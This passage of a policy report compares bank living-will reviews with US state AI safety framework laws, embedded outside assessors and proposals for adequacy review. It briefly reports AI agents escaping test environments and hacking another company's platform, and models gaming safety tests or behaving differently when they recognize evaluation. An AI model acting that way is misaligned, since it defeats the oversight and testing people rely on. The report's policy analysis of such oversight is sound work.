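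A legislature also has to decide who should write the plan. A regulator that will carry out the plan can collect the facts and write it itself. But when only the firm can carry it out, the firm has to do much of the planning, and checking that every section is present won't show whether the plan would work. The FDIC's proposal is therefore a poor precedent for dropping adequacy reviews of such plans.

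The dispute over letters suggests that regulators should put demands that apply to every firm into a rule, after public comment, and use letters to explain what is wrong with one firm's plan. If they need to act quickly, they could issue temporary guidance that expires after one filing cycle unless they turn it into a rule. Under that system, the agencies could still have told Wells Fargo by letter to map its shared services, but they would have had to propose the assurance framework publicly.

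Firms also need a real way to depart from guidance. The law could let a firm use another method if it explains why that method meets the statutory test, and require the regulator to answer the explanation before rejecting the plan. The firm would still take some risk, but the regulator would have to find fault with the method itself rather than reject the plan merely for departing from the guidance.

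## What US laws can do about a vague AI safety framework in 2026

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. None of these laws lets an official reject a framework as inadequate and require the developer to fix it, as the Federal Reserve and the FDIC did with five banks' living wills in April 2016. State officials can act if a developer publishes no framework, leaves out a required topic or breaks its own promises, but they can do much less about a promise so vague that no conduct would clearly break it.

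Of the framework requirements in California, New York and Illinois, only California's is in force in December 2026. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) has applied since January 1, 2026. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 and its final version on March 27, 2026, according to the legal alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). The act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Illinois followed with SB 315 in July 2026. That law also takes effect at the start of 2027, but it does not require developers to have a framework or an audit until January 1, 2028, according to Latham & Watkins's *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026).

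The three laws share much of their wording. *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026), from the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, argues that they amount to a national standard in practice, because developers will offer their most advanced models in all three states.

### What a framework has to cover

All three laws define a frontier model as a general-purpose AI model whose training used more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. Only a "large frontier developer", one that together with its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year, needs a framework.

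The framework has to deal with "catastrophic risk", meaning a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carries out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

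A framework must cover the same ten topics in each state:

- how the developer uses national, international and industry standards
- the thresholds it uses to identify dangerous capabilities
- the safeguards it applies when its tests find such capabilities
- how it reviews the tests and safeguards before releasing a model or using it extensively in-house
- its use of outside assessors
- when it updates the framework
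- how it protects unreleased models from theft or tampering
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents
- the internal governance that makes sure staff follow these processes
- the risks of using its own models internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight

This is a sensible list, but like the 2013 guidance for banks, it sets no standard for the answers. For example, a developer must describe its thresholds, but it chooses how high to set them and whether to express them as numbers. The fourth topic includes the "adequacy of mitigations", but the developer reviews that itself.

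### The three laws compared

The table applies to each law the three questions from the start of this report, on existence, adherence and adequacy. The New York column is based on the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), and the Illinois column is based on the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, with the penalties as Latham & Watkins report them.

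| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework required from | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2028 |
| What it must do | Describe how the developer "approaches" ten topics | Describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" them | Describe how the developer "approaches" them |
| Who receives it | The public, on the developer's website | The public; a state office could also require a copy | The public |
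| Outside audit | None | None | Every year, on compliance |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who can sue for it | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| **Existence:** must there be a framework on set topics? | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Adherence:** must the developer follow it? | Yes | Yes | Yes, and an auditor checks |
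| **Adequacy:** does an official decide whether it is good enough? | No | No | No |
| Can an official reject it or order a rewrite? | No express power | No express power, but the office can make rules | No express power |

The laws are stronger than section 165(d) on adherence, because a bank carries out its resolution strategy only if it fails, while an AI developer has to follow its framework every time it tests or releases a model. Before releasing a model, the developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments, their results and outside evaluators' involvement. It must also send the state a summary of the risks from using its models internally, normally every three months. Outsiders can compare at least some of this with what the developer promised in its framework. All three laws also prohibit materially false or misleading statements about following the framework, unless the statements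 were reasonable and made in good faith.

US laws contain almost nothing that requires a framework to be adequate. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation wrote in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* in August 2026 that the state laws "do not guarantee that frameworks meet a standard of adequacy". California's Office of Emergency Services receives incident reports and risk summaries but has no role in approving frameworks. The state's Department of Technology must recommend updates to the law's definitions each year but doesn't have to read the frameworks. The European Union's AI Act goes further by requiring developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce systemic risks, as well as document how they do it.

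Legislators in California and New York considered stronger versions of their AI safety laws. SB 1047, which California's governor vetoed in September 2024, would have required developers to have safety plans and take reasonable care to avoid critical harms, according to *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025). The attorney general could have sought damages for critical harms caused by a breach of that duty. Because the duty would not have depended on the plan, a developer could not have escaped liability by writing a vague one. SB 53 mentions due care only in the legislature's statement of findings and intent.

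According to a California Assembly committee analysis, *SB 53*, an earlier version of the bill also included annual outside audits, starting in 2030 to give the young auditing industry time to grow. The enacted law has none. New York's legislators also dropped audits from the final RAISE Act, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* reports.

### Would a general statement be enough?

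The invented clauses below show how differently two developers could write about the same topics.

| Topic | Loose clause | Precise clause |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds | "We monitor our models for capabilities that could pose severe risks." | "We class a model as dangerous if it breaks into three of our ten practice networks without human help." |
| Safeguards | "We apply safeguards appropriate to the risk." | "We do not release such a model until outside testers have spent 500 hours trying to defeat its safeguards and failed." |
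| Outside assessors | "We work with external experts where this is useful." | "Two outside firms test each new model for at least three weeks before release." |
| Updates | "We revise this framework as our understanding improves." | "We revise this framework within 60 days of any critical safety incident." |

In ordinary English, even a vague clause describes how a developer "approaches" a topic. A developer sued under SB 53 could point out that the legislature chose that word, and that the law doesn't mention numbers, test methods or deadlines for safeguards.

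The attorney general could reasonably reply that the law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", and that a sentence about appropriate safeguards is hardly a protocol. A developer can also be fined for failing to publish a "compliant document", so publishing a document with the right title is not enough. The legislature found that the state needed "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting", and it told courts to interpret the law liberally to achieve its purposes.

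An entirely vague framework would therefore be legally risky. But a developer is more likely to publish a long document that describes its committees, testing programs and reporting lines in detail, and is vague only about the important parts, such as what test result would stop a release. JPMorgan's rejected playbooks had this weakness, since they listed many actions but linked none of them to a specific trigger. The bank regulators could reject the plan for that reason, but California's attorney general would probably struggle to show that a similar AI framework failed to describe the developer's approach.

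Under SB 53, the attorney general can sue to recover a civil penalty for a deficient framework, but the law doesn't provide for an order to rewrite it or a feedback letter explaining what to fix. A developer that lost the lawsuit would presumably make changes to avoid another penalty, guided only by what the court had said about the old version.

New York's wording is better because it requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each topic. Most people would not call the loose clauses above detailed. The New York State Senate text doesn't define "in detail", but it creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, the state's regulator of banks and insurers. The office may adopt whatever rules it needs to implement the act. It could conceivably rule that a description of a threshold is detailed only if it names the test and the result that counts as crossing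 the threshold. It could also require developers to send it their frameworks.

This may be the most useful power in the three laws for dealing with vagueness. It also fits Gould's argument that regulators should make general demands by rule. The office would have a harder time giving itself the power to reject frameworks, because the act leaves lawsuits over them to the attorney general.

New York has a requirement a little like a license. From January 2027, a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The state can fine a developer $1,000 for each day the statement is missing. But the statement is mostly a registration form listing names, addresses, major owners and contacts, so a developer that completed it could keep operating with an empty safety framework while the attorney general decided whether to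 sue.

### What the Illinois auditors will check

SB 315 requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year from 2028. The auditor must have access to people with technical expertise in frontier model safety. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other. The developer may not make the fee depend on the result, but it still chooses and pays the auditor.

The audit checks whether the developer has complied with the law's section on frameworks. According to the Illinois General Assembly text, the auditor must report whether the developer has "substantially complied" and describe any material deviations. The auditor must also assess the developer's internal controls in detail, including whether the senior staff responsible have real authority, and must see unredacted versions of the documents the developer has published.

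An auditor could therefore find that a framework never explains how the developer approaches one of the ten topics, or that a test took four days when the framework specified three weeks. The law doesn't require the auditor to judge whether three weeks is long enough. If the framework calls only for appropriate testing, the auditor may have little to measure the four days against. The auditor can recommend improvements, but under the law these are meant to ensure compliance, and the developer doesn't have to accept them.

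Illinois officials will also see less than the Federal Reserve and the FDIC, which read banks' full confidential living wills. The auditor reads the developer's full material, and the developer must publish the audit report within 30 days and send a copy to the attorney general and the state's emergency management agency. But the developer may first redact trade secrets and other sensitive material, so the officials who can penalize it normally get the redacted report.

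### Why a vague promise is safer

Under all three laws, a developer is liable for breaking its promises, but no official judges whether it promised enough. This gives its lawyers a reason to remove anything an outsider could easily check.

Suppose a developer thinks there is a 20 percent chance that it will be tempted to release a model before its safety work is finished. If its framework contains the precise clause on safeguards, the attorney general could almost certainly prove a violation, say with 90 percent probability. If it contains the loose clause, the chance of proving one might be 5 percent. With the maximum first penalty of $1 million, the expected fines are:

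$$\text{precise: } 20\% \times 90\% \times \$1\text{m} = \$180{,}000$$

$$\text{loose: } 20\% \times 5\% \times \$1\text{m} = \$10{,}000$$

Both developers behave in exactly the same way, but the one with the loose clause pays $170,000 less in fines because it told the public less.

But $170,000 is almost nothing for a company this size. The smallest developer that needs a framework earns just over $500 million a year, or about $42 million a month. If delaying a release by a month to finish the safety work cost it a tenth of a month's revenue, it would lose about $4 million, so releasing the model and paying the fine would be cheaper. The penalty is per violation, so repeated breaches could cost more, but the maximum fine for a first violation is no more than 0.2 percent of a covered developer's annual revenue.

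The fine alone therefore gives a company little reason to write vaguely or to keep a precise promise. The bigger drawbacks of precision are probably the loss of flexibility and the embarrassment of a proven violation. A company that promises "appropriate testing" can decide later what that means, but one that promises 500 hours and hasn't finished them by the planned release has to delay its product, publicly weaken the promise or break the law.

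A developer can also remove a precise promise before it becomes inconvenient. Under all three laws, it must publish any material change to its framework, with a justification, within 30 days, but nobody has to approve either. The deadline runs from the change, so the developer could apparently use the new version for up to 30 days before telling the public. ARI complains that developers can revise their commitments "at will" under self-regulation, and the state laws mainly add a duty to explain the revisions.

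In February 2026, when SB 53 had been in force for less than two months, Anthropic removed its promises to pause in certain circumstances even if its competitors carried on. A developer would violate SB 53 if it failed to pause when its framework said it would, but it could continue without violating that part of the law if it deleted the promise first.

Anthropic's decision fits the incentive, but that isn't good evidence that the law caused the decision. A company might drop such a promise because it fears a lawsuit, because its rivals never made the same promise, or because it has come to think that pausing while others continue would do no good. SB 53 treats all these reasons the same way, as long as the company publishes a justification.

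### What might push developers to be specific

Developers have reasons besides legal liability to write good frameworks. Major developers were already publishing them voluntarily before any state required it, as the California Legislature acknowledged in its findings. Some may want to reassure customers, investors, employees or governments, and others may think a framework is useful. But the legislature also found that not all developers were reporting consistently or in enough detail, which was one of its reasons for passing the law.

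Publishing AI frameworks should help, because anyone can read the unredacted parts and compare them with a competitor's, whereas most of a living will is confidential. If one company names its tests and thresholds, a customer can ask another why it doesn't. Bank regulators found such comparisons useful in their horizontal reviews. Investors may help less, since analysts hardly ever asked banks about their living wills. A safety framework could matter more to investors if they think an accident would ruin the company, but they would need to understand it well enough to notice what was missing.

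Audits could make frameworks either more specific or vaguer. An auditor needs something to test, and may ask a developer to turn a general aim into a written procedure. The law firm Latham & Watkins already advises developers to prepare for the Illinois audits with measures such as a named safety officer, documented escalation procedures and periodic internal reviews. This should make frameworks more specific about who is responsible. But compliance audits also make developers more likely to be caught breaking a promise, so they may make fewer precise promises about thresholds and safeguards. The firm expects few qualified auditors to be available at first, because safety researchers may lack auditing experience and traditional auditors may not understand the technology.

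Lawsuits under other laws may matter more than the state fines. In November 2026, four advocacy groups prepared a case against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under California's general unfair competition law. One of the groups, Public Citizen, was an early critic of the living wills. Platkin LLP's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) begins with an incident that July in which hundreds of OpenAI's AI agents escaped their test environments and hacked another company's platform. It alleges that OpenAI took days to discover this.

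The groups want a court order, which could require a company to change its conduct, as a fine under SB 53 does not. SB 53 leaves developers' duties under other laws in place, so a developer can't defend itself merely by showing that it followed a vague framework. A developer with specific procedures might find it easier to show a court that it had been careful if it had followed them, but they would be useful evidence against it if it hadn't.

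It is too early to know which of these pressures is stronger. A fair test would compare the same developers' frameworks before and after January 2026, and count how many commitments specify a test, a result, a deadline or a responsible person. It would also need to check whether the numbers in those commitments set a useful standard. For example, a developer could promise to release a model only if it refuses at least half of all requests for help with a cyberattack. A regulator that checks only for precision would have to accept that promise because it is clear and easy to audit, even though the standard is far too low.

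### Whether federal law could displace the state laws

The state laws could also lose their force. President Trump has ordered the Justice Department to look for state AI laws it could challenge as unconstitutional, either for interfering with interstate commerce or for restricting free speech, according to Bloomberg Government's *New York’s RAISE Act Is the Blueprint for AI Regulation to Come* (2026). A free speech challenge could make it harder to require more detailed frameworks, since the requirement would force a company to publish something it had chosen to leave out.

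An executive order can start lawsuits, but it doesn't repeal a state law. The privacy group EPIC has opposed every federal attempt to pre-empt state AI laws since December 2025 and argues that no president or agency can erase them, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (November 29, 2026). Congress has more power to pre-empt state laws, and by its own terms SB 53 does not apply where federal law pre-empts it.

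In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would bar states for three years from making or enforcing laws "targeting the development of AI models." Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard* reports that federal law would instead require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks. A safety group objected that the plan did too little to address the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). All three state laws were still on the books in early December.

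Congress could make a federal law stricter on vague frameworks than the state laws by adding the adequacy review that the states left out. Illinois would let developers comply with its law by meeting any federal standards that the state designates as equivalent. Latham & Watkins thinks a federal framework with audits, incident reports and risk assessments might qualify.

For now, the federal government seems more interested in the models than in the frameworks. In June, Trump signed an order creating a voluntary government review of new frontier models. ARI claims that the review is much less voluntary in practice, and that the administration regularly prevents releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, developers have a more serious version of the banks' complaint about the "oomph" factor, because federal officials can hold up a product without telling its maker what standard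 it has to meet.

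## Applying the bank process to AI safety frameworks: what carries over and what does not

Several people have suggested supervising AI companies the way governments supervise banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes a September 2026 essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed putting outside evaluators inside AI companies and cited the supervisors who work inside banks as a precedent. The advocacy group ARI wants a federal oversight team like the one the Federal Reserve keeps at the largest banks. Both proposals refer to bank supervision in general. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of AI frameworks with living wills, so the one below is this report's own inference.

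### A vague promise goes through the bank process

Suppose Congress adapted the test in section 165(d) to let a regulator reject any framework that "is not credible or would not prevent the release of a dangerous model without adequate safeguards". Suppose a company then filed a framework that promised, "If a model has dangerous cyber capabilities, we will apply appropriate safeguards before releasing it."

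In their ten-page letter to Wells Fargo in 2016, the Federal Reserve and FDIC listed the bank's progress and reminded it of their earlier warnings. They then explained each deficiency and what the bank had to submit. A letter to the AI company, dated March 1, could follow the same pattern:

> You now test every new model for cyber capabilities and have hired outside testers, which is an improvement on last year. However, we have found a deficiency, which we also raised in our last letter. You promise to apply "appropriate safeguards" before releasing a model with dangerous cyber capabilities, but you do not explain which test results would make a model dangerous, how you would check the safeguards, or who could stop a release. Two of your managers could read the same results, reach opposite decisions and both claim to have followed the framework. By May 30 you must send us a revised framework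 that states the test result at which you will treat a model as dangerous and why you chose it, and describes how you test models and safeguards in enough detail for an outside team to repeat the tests. It must also name the officer who decides whether to release a model, set a deadline for that decision and for telling us about it, and show that you have applied the new rule to your two latest models. Stating that your safeguards are proportionate to the risk is not enough. If you do not fix the deficiency, we may stop you from releasing more capable models or limit your own use of them.

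The regulator lets the company choose the threshold, as the bank agencies let JPMorgan choose the numbers for its triggers. But it asks the company to explain its choice, because otherwise the company could comply by choosing an exact threshold that is far too high.

On May 30 the company sends its revision:

| Requirement | What the company sends | Regulator's decision |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold | A model is dangerous if it breaks into three of ten practice networks without human help | Accepted |
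| Tests | The model gets one attempt at each network; outside testers then spend 500 hours trying to defeat the safeguards | Rejected, because one attempt is too few |
| Responsible person | The chief safety officer decides, and only a recorded vote of the board can overrule the decision | Accepted |
| Deadline | The officer decides within five working days of the result and tells the regulator the next day | Accepted |
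| Proof | "We will assess how best to apply the rule to our existing models" | Rejected as a promise of future work |

The number of attempts matters more than it may seem to. Suppose the model has a 10 percent chance of breaking into a network each time it tries. With one attempt at each of the ten networks, it will get into about one of them, which is safely below the threshold. If it has 20 attempts at each, and each attempt is independent of the others, its chance of getting into any particular network is:

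$$1 - 0.9^{20} \approx 88\%$$

It would then get into about nine of the ten. Real attackers can usually keep trying, so the company's threshold means little until it also specifies the number of attempts.

The company's promise to "assess" its existing models is much like Wells Fargo's offer of "further assessment", which the bank agencies refused in December 2016. The AI regulator bars the company from releasing more capable models and gives it another 60 days. In its next revision, the company raises the number of attempts to 20. It also reports that one of its two latest models got into four networks under the new rule, so it has restricted who can use that model. The regulator accepts the revision because the rule has changed a decision, and lifts its ban on releases.

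A year later, the regulator tests whether the company can do what it wrote. The bank agencies did this in 2024 by changing the assumptions behind the banks' derivatives calculations. The AI regulator gives the company ten practice networks it has never seen and asks it to allow the model more thinking time on each attempt. This change is realistic because, as Ball and Ramakrishnan point out, the same model reliably does better on many tasks with more thinking time.

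The regulator wants one set of results within a week and another after the company's usual checks. But the company's testing software works only with its own networks, and its engineers need a month to adapt the software. When they finish, the model breaks into five of the new networks, compared with two of the old ones. The company has followed its framework exactly and was about to release a model that is dangerous by the company's own definition. A regulator could not have discovered this by reading the framework, however precise it was.

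### What carries over

The regulator in the example can send its letter only because the statute lets it judge whether a framework is good enough. Congress could improve on section 165(d) by also defining "credible". For example, a framework might be credible only if a competent outsider with the same test results would make the same decision as the company, and if the safeguards would probably stop the attackers the company expects. Vague promises would fail the first requirement, and precise promises that are too weak would fail the second.

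Written findings that specify a fix for each problem would probably work even better for AI than they did for banks, because AI frameworks are mostly public already. The agencies blacked out the vague statements in Wells Fargo's plan, so other banks could not learn from them. An AI regulator could quote the sentence it rejected and, a few months later, the sentence it accepted in its place. After a round or two, every developer would have examples of both. The regulator would still have to keep some test details confidential, because they could help an attacker.

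An AI regulator should publish its criteria before the first review. The bank agencies published their assessment framework on the day they announced the first joint rejections, which was too late to help those banks. If the AI regulator also sought public comment on criteria that apply to every company, it would avoid most of Gould's objection to the feedback letters.

Deadlines carry over, but an AI regulator also needs the power to stop releases that depend on the deficient part of a framework as soon as it finds the deficiency. A poor living will does no extra harm unless the bank fails, so regulators could reasonably give Wells Fargo five and a half months to fix its plan while it carried on as usual. But an AI company could release a dangerous model while it was still rewriting its framework. In the example, the power to stop releases would cover models with strong cyber capabilities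 but not a cheaper version of a model already on sale.

ARI would go further and halt development or deployment during any dispute over whether a safeguard is adequate. This seems too strict for minor disagreements, and it would give a regulator's staff a lot of power over a company before anyone had shown that the staff were right.

Graduated sanctions make sense for AI too, but they should mostly be restrictions, since fines like those in the state laws can cost a company much less than delaying a release. A restriction also costs a large company more than a small one, so no one has to adjust the penalty for size. The regulator could first stop new releases, then limit the company's internal use of its most capable models, and finally ask a court to order a model's withdrawal. It should announce the next step in advance, as bank regulators did with Wells Fargo. But bank regulators must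 wait two years before they can force a sale, which would be far too long for AI.

The most valuable part of the bank process may be the testing that comes after a plan is drafted, provided regulators test the AI company as well as its model. Apollo Research, which evaluates AI models, argues in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) that many risks depend as much on a company's procedures and controls as on the model. It adds that testing a finished model shortly before release could not have caught July's break-in by OpenAI's agents, because the problem arose much earlier in development.

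### Assessors inside the companies

Some AI companies have begun letting outsiders examine their work in ways that partly resemble bank supervision. On October 15, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that the company had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models. The six-person team uses Anthropic's equipment, offices and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026).

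Anthropic can't veto METR's reports, though it can require some redactions (Boero, 2026, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). This is an improvement on the earlier terms, under which Anthropic had the right to block publication of METR's review of part of its August report (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic did not use that right or redact anything.

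Under the new terms, METR could publish its main conclusions about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). But Anthropic removed most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, saying that publishing it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to tell readers this and to list the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

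Governments don't automatically see the evidence either. Liam Byrne, who chairs the British House of Commons committee responsible for business and science, asked Anthropic for the full report, and the company declined. In a letter on December 4, Byrne (2026) asked again for a copy in confidence, arguing that a reason to keep something out of the newspapers doesn't justify keeping it from a parliamentary committee. Banks, by contrast, must send regulators the confidential section of every living will.

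OpenAI announced its own program on November 16 in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. It chose four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. Each has a narrower job than METR has at Anthropic:

| Assessor | What it examines at OpenAI | Known terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months; two public reports |
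| METR | Bad behavior in the company's largest reinforcement learning run, a form of training by reward; later, its monitoring systems | Sets its own priorities within the selected run |
| Transluce | How well the company's internal tests detect problems such as deception | Six weeks on site |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Works mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, but will publish some findings |

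These details come from Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* and the agreements quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). OpenAI may ask Apollo Research to redact confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable. The assessors can't publish what employees tell them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, the assessors can report the refusal.

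Mowshowitz welcomed the program and called the assessors credible, but thought it offered less than the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised in September. Other safety researchers made the same complaint in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026).

Both companies also choose their assessors and negotiate the terms. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) found that the companies had sought significant control over what assessors could publish, although Amodei had said assessors should publish key findings "without editorial control". The companies were legitimately worried about trade secrets, but someone who had dealt with them told Reuters that those secrets can overlap with the information needed to judge a model's risk.

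None of these assessors can reject a framework, but they can criticize a company in public, and sometimes the company responds. METR (2026) reviewed a section of Anthropic's February risk report, then published an updated review that accounted for changes it expected Anthropic to make. This is a little like a regulator's finding followed by a bank's resubmission, but METR could not set a legal deadline or impose a penalty if the changes never came. Gyges argues that METR is not a meaningful check because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has. This underrates the value of publicity, but Gyges is right that METR can't do what a bank regulator does.

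### Where AI differs from banking

Regulators can measure a bank's liquidity in dollars and have seen many bank runs, but AI researchers have no agreed unit for the danger a model poses. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, describes the science of how humans might lose control of AI as "nascent", with no settled way to measure whether a powerful system might try to undermine that control. A model may score well on safety tests only because its training taught it to game them. Cotra, who worked on METR's investigation of the July break-in, thinks the companies' claims are too imprecise for anyone to verify or disprove. Cotra still expects the industry to need shared, enforced standards, but wants much more evidence to be public first.

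Even a framework that uses a number may leave room for dispute. In the public version of an August 2026 document, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research a lot but had not yet doubled its pace. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that in the private version, the company's central estimate was just below two times the earlier pace, and that it thought the true figure might plausibly be higher. METR calculated a speedup of 1.97 times from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low, but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

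The best reply is that a company can act early enough to allow for the error in its measurements. Suppose it has to take some precaution before AI doubles the speed of its research, and the true figure could be up to 25 percent higher than its estimate. It should then act when the estimate reaches 1.6:

$$1.6 \times 1.25 = 2.0$$

At 1.97, the company would be well past its trigger, so nobody would have to argue about the last 0.03. Banks need a similar margin because their estimates also depend on disputed assumptions.

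The bank process carries over fairly well to hacking, where a company can at least count the networks a model breaks into. It works less well for loss of control, because nobody knows which test result should cause alarm. A regulator could still require a named decision-maker, a deadline and published evidence, but it could not say with much confidence that the company's threshold was right. It should probably base its first rejections on risks that people know how to test.

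Unlike a bank's cash, a model may also behave differently when it recognizes a test. Apollo Research says its earlier work with OpenAI showed that models' behavior is affected by knowing they are being evaluated. A good test result is therefore weaker evidence about an AI model than about a bank's forecasting system. Assessors can partly address this by examining records of training and ordinary internal use, where a model is presumably less likely to suspect a test. This is a strong reason to give regulators access to more than the finished product.

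That access would require staff the government may not have. The Federal Reserve and the FDIC already supervised the largest banks when Congress gave them living wills to review, while Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that the government lacks technical expertise and regulatory capacity in AI. But few companies would need supervision, since Ball and Ramakrishnan put the number of American companies building the most advanced systems at between five and ten. The bank agencies each assigned five or six people to a large bank, and METR and Apollo Research have each sent teams of six. Assigning six examiners to each of ten companies would take 60 people, plus some to compare the companies.

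Hiring 60 good people would still be hard, because AI companies can pay them much more. ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay rules of a national laboratory, regularly moving examiners between companies, and limiting when they can take jobs with a company they examined. Congress would also have to give examiners a legal right to the company's records, since otherwise they would depend on the company's permission, as METR does.

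Delay is a more serious problem. The bank agencies took about nine months on average to respond to the early plans. If an AI company released a major model every three months, it would have released three before learning what was wrong with its framework. Private evaluators have been faster, but not always by much. METR published its view of Anthropic's July 15 models on November 5, nearly four months later.

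A regulator can save time by reviewing a company's rules instead of approving every model. A rule about practice networks also applies to the next model, so the regulator doesn't have to start again with each release. It can also examine several companies together. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI over a single month. Much of the banks' wait came after staff had finished their reviews, while the agencies were deciding what to say. A statute could give the regulator 60 days to decide and require it to explain any delay publicly.

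ARI proposes letting a few senior officials halt a company's activities immediately in an emergency. The order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. This power would be useful if a framework proved dangerously wrong between reviews, but it would be a poor substitute for a proper review.

Precise rules can also lock in the wrong practice. California's SB 1047 would have applied to models that needed more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations to train. In September 2024, while the bill awaited the governor's decision, OpenAI released the first version of o1, which improved mainly by reasoning for longer before it answered. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, the smaller o1-mini outperformed many leading models at mathematics and coding, yet almost certainly would have fallen below the threshold. The threshold was therefore going out of date before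 the governor vetoed the bill.

A regulator that makes each company state its own rule runs less of this risk than one that writes the same rule for everyone. If one company chooses a bad test, the others will not automatically copy it, and the regulator can compare the results. Companies also need some way to change a threshold that turns out to be mistaken, or they would have to avoid strict rules. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argues that they should be able to loosen a rule on good evidence, but that the bar should be much higher than it is now, especially when a company is about to release a model. A regulator could apply this by requiring approval before a company weakens a threshold but only notice when it tightens one.

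Finally, the requirement that two regulators agree blocked some findings against banks, such as the FDIC's against Citigroup in 2024. For AI, Congress could instead give the decision to one agency and let the company appeal quickly to a court. The appeal would guard against a hasty rejection without giving a second regulator a veto. But a single agency is easier for the industry or a president to influence. Publishing the staff's recommendation along with the agency's decision would at least make such influence easier to notice.

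### Who should decide whether a framework is good enough

ARI has the most detailed proposal for an adequacy review. It would cover developers that have trained, or begun training, a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and that spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Their frameworks would have to address weapons, cyberattacks, automated AI research, large-scale manipulation and loss of control. For each risk, a developer would explain its tests and why they were sufficient, set a threshold defined by test results or a model's behavior, and say when it would notify the government. The developer would also name an officer responsible for the framework.

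The promise of "appropriate safeguards" in the example would not meet these requirements. Government examiners would check whether the developer followed its framework and whether the framework met federal minimum standards. Private firms might eventually help check compliance, but only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate. ARI explains much less about how a developer would correct a rejected framework, and the feedback letters could supply that detail.

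ARI's standards would also become stricter over time. Regulators could change a technical requirement as safety research advanced, but could not reduce the public's existing margin of safety. The risk is that regulators will sometimes set a standard too high and find it hard to admit the mistake. ARI partly addresses this by having the system expire after nine years unless Congress renews it.

In a paper for the Carnegie Endowment, Ball and Ramakrishnan argue that a law should regulate large AI developers as companies, perhaps selected by their research spending, rather than regulate particular models or uses. Living wills work this way, since regulators review a whole bank and not one loan. The approach suits frameworks because a company's procedures for testing, security and internal use apply to many models. But Ball and Ramakrishnan take no position on whether a regulator should be able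 to reject a framework. They think the main task for now is to help policymakers and the public understand the risks.

A principle-based law would set out what companies must achieve and leave the details for later, as some commenters wanted for living wills in 2011. SB 1047's duty to take reasonable care was one such principle. A law like this would not have gone out of date when o1 appeared, but on its own it would leave companies guessing what the principle required until a court or regulator told them. The banks complained about the same problem for years. The bank process suggests a compromise in which the statute contains the principle and the regulator's letters explain how each company must meet it.

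Many people in the industry now say they want to be regulated. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all called for strict limits on the same day. That doesn't mean they want a government official to grade their frameworks. *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future* (Merchant, 2026) quotes Politico's description of a bill that Anthropic was circulating in October, which would let the government block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of a catastrophe on the scale that SB 53 describes. If that description is accurate, the power would be of little use against a vague framework, because the regulator would have to wait until a particular model was about to cause a disaster.

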